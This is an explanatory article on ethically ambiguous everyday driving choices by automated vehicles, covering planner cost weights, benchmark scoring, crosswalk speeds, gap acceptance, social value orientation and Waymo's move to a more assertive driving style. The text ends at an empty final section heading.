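# Ethically ambiguous everyday driving decisions by automated vehicles

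## Everyday driving decisions with no clearly right answer

An automated vehicle is one whose software steers, brakes and accelerates. On a city trip, that software has to decide how fast to pass a crosswalk when a parked van hides the kerb, how long to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic, and how much room to leave a cyclist. Most of these decisions have an uncontroversial answer. Some have no option that is clearly best for everyone, because what suits the passenger is worse for a pedestrian or another driver. A single choice can look trivial because it involves only a few seconds or half a metre. How seriously to take these choices depends on what is in conflict and how often the same software repeats them.

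### How the software picks a path and a speed

The motion planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the middle of a stack. The top layer, decision-making, works over seconds to minutes and chooses actions such as overtaking, yielding or taking another route. Motion planning turns that decision into a path that avoids collisions, trajectory optimisation adds timings and speeds that the vehicle can physically manage, and a controller moves the wheels and brakes and corrects errors. These layers are less distinct in real systems, and people often call the whole middle part the planner.

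The task has a standard mathematical form. Let $x(t)$ stand for the vehicle's state at time $t$ (position, heading, speed) and $u(t)$ for the controls. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost

$$J = \int_0^T \ell\big(x(t), u(t)\big)\, dt + \Phi\big(x(T)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ measures whatever is undesirable at each moment, such as delay, jolts or closeness to other people, and the integral adds it up until the plan ends at time $T$. The last term, $\Phi$, penalises a bad final position, for instance one far from the goal. The search covers only *admissible* plans, which keep the state and controls inside permitted sets throughout.

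An engineer who wants to discourage something can make it a constraint or a cost. A constraint rules a plan out whatever its other merits. A cost makes the plan less attractive, but other advantages can outweigh it, depending on the weights in the cost function. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a racing car whose cost function contains only lap time. The best plan is then to drive at full throttle and steer at the physical limit. Unless a cost discourages it, a planner will use all the room the constraints leave, and in traffic other people share that room. The distinction between constraints and costs is not always sharp. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Teng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. A soft constraint can be violated at a penalty, so it amounts to a cost with a large weight.

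Both devices appear in the score that researchers use on NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving planners. *PlanWAM* (2026), a paper on a learned planner, gives the formula for the benchmark's first version:

$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ falls to zero when the vehicle is at fault in a collision with another road user, and $DAC$ when it leaves the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero, and they act much like constraints. The remaining terms are time-to-collision ($TTC$, which drops when the plan heads towards an imminent crash), progress along the route ($EP$) and comfort ($C$). These are added together, so a planner can offset a loss on one with a gain on another, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out for comfort and progress. Time-to-collision and progress each have a weight of 5, so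 losing a tenth of a point on the first and gaining a tenth on the second leaves the score unchanged.

The formula scores planners in research and does not control anyone's car, but choosing the weights 5, 5 and 2 is still partly a moral choice. The progress and comfort terms cover only the vehicle and its occupants, and no term measures how long a pedestrian waits at the kerb.

Many newer planners have no hand-written cost function to inspect. Teng and colleagues contrast pipeline designs with end-to-end learning. In a pipeline, separate modules perceive, plan and control, so an engineer can trace a bad manoeuvre to the module at fault. In end-to-end learning, one network turns raw sensor data into driving commands, and the reason for a mistake is hard to recover. Such a network still trades delay against risk at some rate, but engineers cannot read that rate directly from the network, because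 it comes from the training examples they select and the results they reward.

Who can correct a driving decision depends on the vehicle. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive most of a trip, but the person behind the wheel remains responsible at all times (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). Tesla's small print still required that person to watch the road in November 2026 (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026). If the car creeps too timidly past a crosswalk, the driver can press the accelerator. Nobody on board a driverless taxi can do that, so the software's choice stands. Alphabet's Waymo had opened its driverless taxi service in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

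Several parties have a stake in that choice. The passenger wants to arrive quickly, comfortably and unhurt. Pedestrians and cyclists are called vulnerable road users because they have no vehicle body to protect them, and a collision that would dent a car can kill them. Other drivers want to keep moving and to predict what the automated vehicle will do. The public, including people who will never ride in an automated vehicle, has an interest in safe streets, flowing traffic and clean air. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. On those trips, the interests on the vehicle's side are those of the company and the next customer.

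### What makes a decision ethically ambiguous

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, call a driving situation ethically ambiguous when human interests conflict and no course of action is clearly optimal. Conflict alone would cover all driving, because any moving car puts somebody at a little risk for somebody's convenience. One of the experts they interviewed remarked that putting zero risk first could mean no movement at all. But some conflicts are easy to resolve. Stopping for a woman already on the crosswalk delays the passenger by five seconds, and nobody finds that choice hard. The definition therefore depends mostly on the word "clearly", but it sets no threshold, so reasonable people will draw the line in somewhat different places.

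The definition leaves out emergencies in which everyone gains from the same action. If a lorry cuts in sharply ahead, for example, braking at once protects both the passenger and the lorry driver. Guidelines from the UN Economic Commission for Europe compare automated vehicles with a model of a "competent and careful" human driver in such cut-ins and when the car in front brakes suddenly. Suryana and colleagues class these cases as ethically straightforward. Fewer cases probably qualify than it seems, because hard braking no longer serves everyone if a motorcyclist is close behind the automated vehicle.

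It also leaves out unavoidable crashes, which philosophers call trolley cases after a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the driving version, a collision is certain, the vehicle can still control whom it hits, and the result of each option is known. In an ethically ambiguous decision, it is possible that no one will be hurt whichever option the vehicle takes. The trade-off is between a small chance of injury and considerations of time, comfort and courtesy.

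Technical uncertainty is easy to confuse with ethical ambiguity. A vehicle's planning software may be unable to distinguish a child at the kerb from a post box. That uncertainty alone creates no ethical conflict, because everyone wants the software to identify the object correctly. A rough way to separate the two is to imagine that everyone concerned agrees on the facts and the odds, and ask whether they would still disagree about what the vehicle should do. If they would not, the dispute is technical.

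### Three cases

When a parked van blocks the view of a crosswalk, an automated vehicle has to decide how much to slow down. Its stopping distance is $d = v t_r + v^2/2a$, where $v$ is its speed, $t_r$ the delay before the brakes take effect and $a$ the deceleration. For a quick system on a dry road, plausible values are half a second for $t_r$ and 7 metres per second squared for $a$. The vehicle then needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, about 9 from 30 km/h and about 5 from 20 km/h. If somebody steps out from behind the van 8 metres ahead, only the vehicle at 20 km/h stops in time. Slowing down that far delays the passenger and any following traffic by a few seconds on every pass, though nearly always nobody steps out.

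The case meets the definition even though it arises from uncertainty. A planner that could see through obstructions would drive on past an empty kerb and stop for an occupied one, and the conflict would vanish. But no planner can do this, and agreement on the odds does not settle the speed. Even if everyone accepts that a pedestrian steps out once in two thousand passes, a parent who lives on the street and a passenger who is late for work could still want different speeds.

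A left turn across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right, is a clear example. The vehicle could safely take a short gap, but the oncoming driver would have to ease off the accelerator. Or it could wait for a longer gap while its passenger and three cars behind it wait too. Perfect knowledge of everyone's position and speed would do little to settle the choice, because the disagreement is mainly about who should give up a few seconds, and physical risk is only a minor factor.

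In a third, messier case, a pedestrian stands at the kerb and may be about to cross or just waiting for a friend, while another car follows close behind the automated vehicle. Braking firmly favours the pedestrian but exposes the people in both cars to the risk of a rear-end collision. Driving on avoids that risk but leaves the pedestrian waiting, or risks hitting them if they step out. Part of the difficulty is technical, and predicting the pedestrian's intention better would help, as would slowing early and gently. A real conflict would still remain, and blaming the driver behind for following too closely does not resolve it.

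According to *FlowR2A* (2026), NAVSIM's scoring counts three kinds of collision as the automated vehicle's fault: front collisions, collisions with stopped objects, and sideways collisions that happen while the vehicle straddles lanes or has left the drivable area. Being hit from behind is not on the list, so a planner tuned to the score gains nothing by protecting the people in the following car, except where the comfort term happens to penalise harsh braking. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it is harder to defend as a way to decide whose safety counts, because a child in the back seat of the following car has broken no rule.

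Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that normal driving contains no moral conflicts, because a vehicle can satisfy every road user's claim to safety at once, if necessary by keeping longer distances or passing cyclists more slowly. On their view, competing claims arise in abnormal conditions, such as an inevitable collision or a risky manoeuvre. They are right about nearly every trip if safety means that the vehicle hits nobody, but the argument looks weaker if safety is a matter of degree. A passenger gives up some time when the vehicle slows down to pass a cyclist, and people disagree about how much it should slow down. Road users also have interests in time and peace of mind, and these can conflict, as when two drivers want the same gap in traffic. Evans and colleagues do have a point about proportion, since the stakes for any one person in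 these cases are small and the word "dilemma" overstates them.

### From a driving choice to a policy

Soon after an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Himmelreich argued in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* that small stakes can add up. Himmelreich, a philosopher working with car engineers at Stanford, had expected lab meetings about whose life a car should save, but the engineers kept discussing how it should approach a crosswalk.

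The argument assumes that someone must decide in advance how the vehicle will behave. A human driver who sees the parked van slows down by feel and could not say by how much, but software needs a number or a way to calculate one. Suryana and colleagues likewise contrast human drivers, who judge case by case, with automated vehicles, whose makers must encode the trade-off beforehand.

A network that imitates human drivers needs no explicit number, but Himmelreich argues that machine learning does not solve the problem. Engineers would still be making wide-ranging decisions about safety and mobility, and people are a poor model to copy. Researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians at crosswalks as passed white ones, and that the black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross. Human conduct can easily become the standard, as in the second version of the NAVSIM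 score. *PlanWAM* describes a filter that waives a penalty whenever the human driver in the recording scored zero on the same item. This is reasonable if the driver crossed a line to get round a broken-down lorry, but less so if the driver was merely careless. With learned planners, designers therefore still fix the behaviour, but indirectly, through the data and the scores they choose.

Automated driving also copies each decision across a fleet, because the vehicles run much the same software. A choice about crosswalks applies at every crosswalk the fleet passes, and Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, by Hubbard's account of the state regulator's data. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School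 Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The rules about school buses are clear, so the case is not ethically ambiguous, but it shows the effect of shared software, since a regulator does not open a query into 2,895 human drivers because some of them passed a bus. Himmelreich considers a future in which all cars drive themselves. Today several companies' software shares the streets with a great many human drivers, so each copied choice affects only part of the traffic.

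The last premise is that small differences matter when they add up over many rides. Suppose that each of those September rides passed one crosswalk with a blocked view, and that a cautious setting added four seconds there. That one parameter would add about 1,700 hours of travel time in one state in one month. The slower approach would also prevent injuries that are very unlikely on any single pass but close to certain to happen to somebody over enough passes.

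Himmelreich concludes that "algorithms become policy". Aggregate effects alone do not quite justify this conclusion, since human drivers' habits at crosswalks have far larger effects and nobody calls them a policy. Unlike those habits, a fleet's crosswalk speed is set by someone who could have chosen differently and can change it on every vehicle with a software update. It also binds pedestrians who never agreed to it. In these respects it resembles a speed limit. Himmelreich also claims that a city or a society has to agree on the answers, which requires a separate argument.

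### Objections

Rare crashes also recur at scale. If a true trolley case came up once in ten million rides, a service as busy as Waymo's in California would meet one every six or seven months. Rarity alone therefore does not justify setting trolley problems aside, though *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) repeats the familiar complaint that they rarely happen in daily driving.

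There are two reasons to doubt that trolley cases are a useful model for everyday driving. A vehicle with enough time and grip to choose whom it hits can often stop instead, and a vehicle that has lost control cannot choose at all. Trolley cases also compare lives with lives, so a verdict on five deaths against one does not show how to weigh a four-second delay against a one-in-a-million chance of a broken leg. Noah Goodall's proposal to treat driving as risk management is meant to handle that kind of comparison.

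Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, defend trolley cases against the common objections that they assume outcomes are certain and ignore legal liability. A philosopher can write a case in which the switch has an 80 per cent chance of working, or in which the person who pulls it has to pay damages. An artificial case holds everything else fixed so that one value stands out, and the judgement it produces tests a general principle.

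Basl and Behrends argue that it is a mistake to program a car with the verdict from a trolley case. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One would devote half of the training data to crash scenarios. The other would include none, because such training could make the vehicle worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes. If the second programmer has the facts right, the principle of saving the most lives recommends a vehicle that may, in some very rare crash, steer into five people and spare one. This seems a fair account of what trolley cases can contribute to everyday driving decisions. A well-built case might show whether a passenger who chose to travel owes something extra to a bystander who did not, but it will not show how much the car should slow down as a result.

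Traffic law settles many routine cases, including the school bus. In the rest, it mostly sets who has priority and where the outer limits lie, and between those limits it tends to rely on phrases such as "reasonable care". Passing the parked van may be lawful at both 20 and 35 km/h. For the planner, the law supplies constraints but leaves most of the weights open. Even where the law is clear, people sometimes still argue about what the vehicle should do. In one such case, which Suryana and colleagues put to their experts, a vehicle is stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed and its passenger is due at a meeting. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid double line forbids crossing.

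Better technology will reduce the trade-off but not remove it. Himmelreich imagines vehicles that coordinate so smoothly that junctions no longer need traffic lights, and if every vehicle took part, most of the difficulty of the left turn would disappear. But pedestrians and cyclists have no data link, and braking has physical limits. Himmelreich also points out that no car moving faster than walking pace can avoid a child who runs into the road at the last second. Even with a reaction time of zero, the vehicle in the crosswalk example would need about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h. With better sensors and brakes, a vehicle that once had to pass the van at 20 km/h to keep the risk down to a certain level may now manage 28 km/h at the same risk, or stay at 20 km/h and be safer than before. The passenger would prefer the extra speed and the pedestrian would prefer the extra safety, so somebody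 at the company has to decide how to divide the gain.

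## Assertive and conservative driving

Dividing a gain between speed and safety is one example of a choice that recurs at junctions, behind slow traffic and at the kerb. Together, these choices make up a vehicle's driving style. Conservative driving means demanding larger gaps, yielding more and slowing earlier. Assertive driving means accepting smaller gaps, yielding less and waiting less, within the planner's safety limits. Much of a driving style can be described by a few quantities that a bystander could measure with a stopwatch.

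### The parameters of driving style

The accepted gap is the shortest break in traffic that a road user will move into. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, measure it as the time an approaching car would take to reach a crosswalk if it kept its current speed. In earlier studies they cite, the average gap pedestrians accept is between three and seven seconds. A planner waiting to turn left can apply the same measure to oncoming cars. If the next car is 70 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, the gap is about five seconds, so a vehicle that requires four seconds would turn, while one that requires six would wait.

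Following time is the distance to the car in front divided by the follower's speed. At 50 km/h, a following time of one second is a gap of 14 metres, and two seconds is 28. According to *How should autonomous vehicles drive?* (Bin-Nun, Derler and colleagues, 2022), UN rules govern the following distance of vehicles in which a human must supervise or stand ready to take over.

Assertive and conservative vehicles also differ in how fast they approach places where something blocks the view, and in how long they stay behind a stopped delivery van or a slow cyclist before pulling out. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any company's cars.

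| Parameter | Conservative | Assertive | Who mainly pays for the assertive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap for a left turn | 7 s | 5 s | Oncoming drivers, who may have to ease off |
| Following time | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | People in both cars, who lose safety margin |
| Speed past a blocked crosswalk | 20 km/h | 35 km/h | Anyone who steps out |
| Wait behind a stopped van | 30 s | 5 s | Oncoming traffic and people near the van |

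These numbers can vary independently. A car can leave a long gap in front and yet pull around a stopped van after five seconds, so calling the whole vehicle "assertive" or "conservative" leaves out much of how it drives. The numbers also interact. When a vehicle keeps a long following time, other drivers are more likely to cut in, and the vehicle drops back again after each cut-in. Engineers don't set these numbers directly in a learned planner, but a tester can record the gaps it accepts over a thousand left turns and examine their distribution.

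### Aggressive, unlawful and efficient driving

As a rough test, a maneuver is aggressive if it is safe only when the other person reacts. Suppose a left turn takes four seconds. A vehicle that turns into a five-second gap is being assertive, since it has a second to spare even if the oncoming driver doesn't brake. Turning into a three-second gap would be aggressive, because the turn works only if that driver slows down. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) reports that Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has a rule to this effect, that right of way is "given, not aggressively taken". The test is harder to apply in practice, because a planner that predicts when other drivers will yield can come to depend on their yielding.

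Whether a manoeuvre is lawful is separate from whether it is assertive or conservative. An illegal U-turn on an empty road makes nobody wait. Driving at the limit while everyone else speeds is lawful and conservative, though it may not be the safest choice. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Driverless Cars Think* uses speeding traffic to argue that a vehicle cannot both always drive as safely as possible and always follow the law, so its developer has to choose between them.

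Some driving saves time at nobody's expense, and it is simply efficient. The controller that Kapania and colleagues built has a rule for this. It compares when the pedestrian will reach the car's lane with when the car will reach the crosswalk:

$$t_{adv} = \frac{x_v - x_p}{\dot{x}_p} - \frac{d}{v}$$

Here $x_v - x_p$ is how far the pedestrian still has to walk to the car's lane, $\dot{x}_p$ is their walking speed, $d$ is the car's distance to its stopping point in front of the crosswalk and $v$ is its speed. If the result exceeds four seconds, the car drives on. Suppose a pedestrian has just stepped off the far kerb of a wide road, 12 metres from the car's lane, and walks at 1.2 metres per second. They will reach the lane in ten seconds. A car 18 metres from its stopping point at 4.5 metres per second will reach that point in four. The difference is six seconds, so the car can pass without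 making the pedestrian break stride. With a threshold of one second, the same rule would let cars pass right in front of pedestrians, which would be assertive driving at best. Whether the car may legally pass also depends on the state. As Kapania and colleagues read the state rules, a driver in California must heed a pedestrian anywhere on the crosswalk, while a driver in Louisiana must heed only one on the car's own half. On that reading, the harmless manoeuvre in the example is legal in Louisiana but an offence in California.

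### The blocked crosswalk in numbers

In the earlier example of the van parked beside a crosswalk, a car with the same half-second delay but slightly gentler braking, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 10 from 30 km/h. If somebody steps out 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h just stops in time. At 50 km/h, the car covers 7 metres before its brakes act, slows over the remaining 3, and hits the person at about 45 km/h.

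The delay is small: a car takes 6 seconds to cover a 50-metre approach at 30 km/h, 2.4 seconds longer than at 50 km/h. Slowing down and getting back up to speed at a gentle 2 metres per second squared each add roughly half a second, which brings the delay to about 3.5 seconds a pass, or 975 hours over a million passes.

Any choice between the two speeds implies a judgment about how much delay is acceptable to prevent an injury. If slowing down prevented one serious injury in ten million passes, the delay per injury prevented would total 6,700 hours, about nine months of one person's time, and most people would accept that. If it prevented one in a billion, the delay would total 670,000 hours, close to a human lifetime, and the right choice would no longer be obvious. The true rate will differ from street to street. Adding up the delays also treats 2.4 seconds lost on each of millions of journeys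 as comparable to a serious injury to one person, and someone could reasonably reject that comparison.

An engineer could avoid the exchange by making the hazard a constraint, so that the car never drives faster than it can stop for a person who might appear at distance $s$. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t_r^2 + \frac{2s}{a}} - t_r\right).$$

With the values above, the car can drive at up to 30 km/h if a person could appear 10 metres ahead, 19 km/h at 5 metres, and 10 km/h at 2 metres. On a street with parked cars, somebody can nearly always appear 2 metres ahead, so the strict constraint would make the car crawl down every such street. This is a good reason to treat the hazard as a weighted penalty instead and accept that the weight is a moral choice.

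In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018), Thornton, Lewis and colleagues tried to make that choice explicitly. In value-sensitive design, engineers name the human values at stake, translate them into specifications, build and test a design, and revise it. For the blocked crosswalk, Thornton and colleagues started from safety, legality and mobility. They designed a speed controller that continually estimates the probability that somebody is crossing, and tested it on an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), adds a second round of design. It also links the engineer's tools to moral philosophy, matching constraints with an ethics of duties and cost terms with an ethics of consequences, and using virtue ethics to help motivate the weights.

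*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) gives an example of such weights. In its simulation, a large vehicle hides part of a crosswalk on a two-lane road. The controller earns 100 points for finishing the route, loses 50 if it fails to yield to a pedestrian, and loses 5 for driving faster than 6 metres per second (22 km/h) while it cannot see whether anyone is crossing. These weights make a certain speed penalty as bad as a one-in-ten chance of failing to yield. That ratio is an ethical judgement, and the paper does not derive it from anything.

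Thornton compared this controller with a simpler one that slowed the car in proportion to how much of the scene its sensors could not see. With a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, the simple controller slowed down to steer round the obstruction, then sped up again and narrowly missed the person. The controller with the weights slowed to about 2 metres per second and crept up behind the parked vehicle until it was too close to get round, which Thornton judged "too conservative". Slowing was right because a pedestrian was there, but getting stuck had no benefit. The car got stuck partly because its steering software planned less far ahead at low speed and could no longer find a path round the vehicle. Conservative behaviour can thus result from an engineering detail rather than a deliberate policy.

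Kapania and colleagues later compared their controller with their own version of the one in Thornton's thesis, running each through 750 simulated crossings at a crosswalk with a clear view. Both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. Thornton's slowed down even when the pedestrian was waiting for the car to pass, because it allowed for the chance that they might step out late. The other kept its speed until the pedestrian moved, as one of its design specifications required, and it disturbed traffic less. But when a pedestrian stepped out about two seconds before the car would reach them, it sometimes had to brake harder than the comfortable 2 metres per second squared, and with less time than that it accelerated and passed at least 2 metres from them. This counts as a success in the simulation, but a person on the crosswalk might well call it a near miss. The study could not test how people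 would react, because the pedestrian was virtual even in the trials with a real car.

### Social value orientation

The weights in these controllers are specific to one crosswalk. Psychologists have a more general number for how much one person cares about another's outcome, and planner designers have borrowed it. Social value orientation is an angle, $\varphi$, that fixes an agent's utility when its choice affects itself and someone else:

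$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward and $r_2$ the other's. At 0° the agent is egoistic and considers only its own reward. At 45° it is prosocial and weighs both rewards equally. At 90° it is altruistic and considers only the other's reward, and at −45° it is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

Suppose an oncoming driver could let a car turn left by giving up 2 seconds, which would save the turning car 10 seconds. The driver's utility from yielding is $-2\cos\varphi + 10\sin\varphi$, which is positive for any angle $\varphi$ above about 11°, so even a mostly selfish driver should yield.

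Suppose an automated vehicle could take a short gap that would save it 6 seconds and delay the oncoming driver by 3. Its utility from going is $6\cos\varphi - 3\sin\varphi$, so it goes at any angle below 63°. A prosocial vehicle, at 45°, can therefore be assertive. If two cars behind the oncoming driver would also lose 3 seconds each, the threshold falls to 34° and the prosocial vehicle waits. But if three cars are also queueing behind the automated vehicle and each would save 6 seconds, other people gain 18 seconds and lose 9, so even a wholly altruistic vehicle should take the gap. The angle does not determine what the vehicle should do until someone has decided who counts as "the other", nor does it specify how to convert a fright or a small risk of injury into seconds.

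*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) uses the angle mainly to predict how people will drive. Its planner treats traffic as a game and looks for an equilibrium, a set of plans that no driver could improve on alone. It estimates a human driver's angle by calculating how the driver would move at various angles and choosing the angle that best matches the car's actual path. On 92 merges recorded on a Los Angeles highway, treating every driver as egoistic gave an error in predicted positions 5 per cent lower than that of a model without interaction between drivers. The error was 18 per cent lower with the best fixed angle for each driver, and 25 per cent lower when the estimate could change during the merge.

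Merging drivers also scored as more competitive than the drivers around them. In one example, a driver had an egoistic angle while blocking a merging car, a more prosocial one while dropping back to let it in, and an egoistic one again once it had merged. Because the angle can shift within seconds, it seems to describe a manoeuvre more than a character trait, although its name suggests a trait.

The planning half of the work was tested only in simulation. An automated vehicle waiting to turn left let two egoistic cars pass, then turned in front of an altruistic one that slowed down. A sensible human driver would do the same, and it is hard to object to a single such turn. But a whole fleet following this policy would wait for selfish drivers and use software to detect generous ones and go ahead of them. Predicting other drivers accurately does not settle which angle the vehicle itself should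 have. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial angle may be desirable, but also that the user could specify it or that it could become more competitive during merges.

Later planners have used the measure in both roles. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates other drivers' angles to infer whether they will yield. In *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, Crosato, Wei and colleagues use the angle in the vehicle's own decisions around pedestrians. Their aim was to prevent "freezing", in which a planner overestimates the risk of collision and stops when it could safely go. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) answers the question of who counts, at least for delay, by having vehicles weigh their own travel time against the extra delay that one more vehicle making the same choice would cause to all traffic.

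*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a paper on simulating traffic, argues that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one. Because the two weights lie on a circle, lowering one raises the other, so no angle describes a driver who cares little about anybody's safety, including their own. The paper also points out that drivers can care about each other's safety and comfort but cannot see each other's goals, such as getting to a hospital appointment on time.

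In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play 3,456 on-screen games in which one player controlled a pedestrian's speed and the other a car's. Players earned points for going first and lost points for changing speed, and a collision took 150 points from the pedestrian and 100 from the car. The researchers inferred an angle for each player from the state of play, with a larger angle indicating more deference. In the smoothest games, the two angles quickly came to add up to about 90°, so that one player claimed priority and the other gave way. Below 90° both pushed ahead, and above it both held back. Because the angles were inferred from the state of play, this result partly redescribes one player going and the other waiting. It is still evidence against a single correct setting, since a very deferential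 car does badly when it meets a deferential pedestrian. Language models told to put avoiding collisions first did avoid them, but they went first much less often than people do.

Yang and colleagues then gave the models the norms they had extracted from good games. Smaller models trained on the result scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy when they played with people, and 43 per cent more than pairs of humans did. But one of those norms deserves suspicion. When the car and pedestrian started with equal positions and speeds, the car tended to go first because the pedestrian had more to lose. Software that learns this norm will coordinate smoothly by letting the more dangerous party go first. The points system was designed to mimic this imbalance on real streets, so the result describes how people cope with the imbalance and gives no reason to think it is fair.

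### Waymo's change of style

For years, Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco were known for their deference. In an NPR interview published by KRWG as *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that if a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the human go first. By late 2025, Waymos were much more likely to take their turn.

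Waymo changed the software on purpose. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, who said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that cars that are too passive disrupt other traffic, and that the change was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", where the streets are so busy. Other road users could share the first reason, but the second is mainly the company's own, unless more driverless taxis are good for the city.

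Bindley reports several kinds of behaviour. Taking a turn at a four-way stop is assertive. So is starting to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian has cleared the front of the car, as a Waymo did when it startled Marc Schreiber on a crosswalk. At another four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, which is closer to aggressive. An illegal U-turn in San Bruno and a lane change without a signal were unlawful, and an assertive style isn't needed to explain either. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents, but did defend crossing a double line to get round a stopped lorry as a case where rules conflict. Bindley told NPR that Waymo denied deliberately designing its cars to bend rules. The reports of the cars' behaviour come from residents, riders and a police officer, and include no measurements of gaps or waiting times before and after the change,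 so they show that the style changed but not by how much.

Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, describes a video from San Francisco of a Waymo trying to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that California regulators banned the company's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including an attempt to pass a rolling roadblock. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide. On 20 November it recalled its cars for a software update, citing problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic.

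In Hogan's account, neither the regulators nor Waymo, in its recall, blamed the new tuning for these events, though some commentary has encouraged that connection. MotorBiscuit, for example, covered the change of style in the same article as 19 reports from schools in Austin of Waymos illegally passing stopped buses. A vehicle that fails to recognise a roadblock will treat the police cars as slow traffic and pass them under either style, but a more patient one would wait longer before trying. That delay could give a remote operator or a police officer time to step in. Waiting before passing therefore gives some protection against perception errors, and a company that shortens the wait should expect more of those errors to lead to incidents.

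### Whether caution is itself a harm

The case against conservative driving begins with waiting, which grows faster than the gap a vehicle demands. If oncoming cars arrive at random at a rate of $q$ per second, a driver who needs a gap of $T$ seconds waits on average

$$W = \frac{e^{qT} - 1}{q} - T.$$

If an oncoming car arrives every ten seconds on average, raising the required gap from 5 to 7 seconds lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 seconds, which hardly matters. If one arrives every 2.5 seconds, the same change lengthens the wait from 11 to 32 seconds, and the drivers queued behind are delayed too. Actual waits will differ because real traffic bunches up behind signals, but this is roughly how caution that is harmless in a suburb can block a junction in San Francisco. Ludwick's first reason is therefore plausible, but it supports assertiveness mainly in dense traffic at busy times.

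Caution may also be dangerous. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes in California in which human drivers had rear-ended the automated vehicle in 57 per cent of cases, often because it did something they did not expect. One of the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed warned that needless stops and excessive yielding frustrate other drivers, who may then overtake where they should not. The 57 per cent figure does not show how often automated vehicles are rear-ended, because a vehicle that hardly ever hits anything will have a high proportion of rear-end collisions among its few crashes. The complaint is also about unexpected behaviour, which is different from slowness. A car that slows early and smoothly for a blocked crosswalk is conservative and easy to predict, while one that brakes hard at a shadow is neither safe nor considerate. Making conservative cars more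 predictable would remove much of the danger without making them less conservative.

Stalled vehicles often come up in this debate, but they are weak evidence. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quoted a San Francisco resident's post about six cars from Cruise, then a rival driverless taxi service, that stood at a junction for 20 minutes and stopped traffic. Later, during a power cut in the same city, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in junctions and live traffic lanes. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that this shows the need for a minimum requirement for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", the technical standard's term for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot complete its trip. Both incidents were system failures that a more assertive gap setting would probably not have prevented. They do show that stopping is not always the safe and neutral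 choice, since a stationary car can block an ambulance.

Assertive driving can also be defended by its effect on how many people use driverless taxis. If these taxis crash less than people do, a style so timid that nobody wants to use them or share a road with them will leave more people driving themselves, and more people will get hurt. This argument is sound only if assertive cars keep their safety advantage and riders switch from their own cars rather than from buses. Without a limit, it could also justify any change that saves time, since any such change might attract more riders. A company that relies on it ought to show that a particular change of setting attracted enough new riders to justify the change.

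### Who pays for assertiveness

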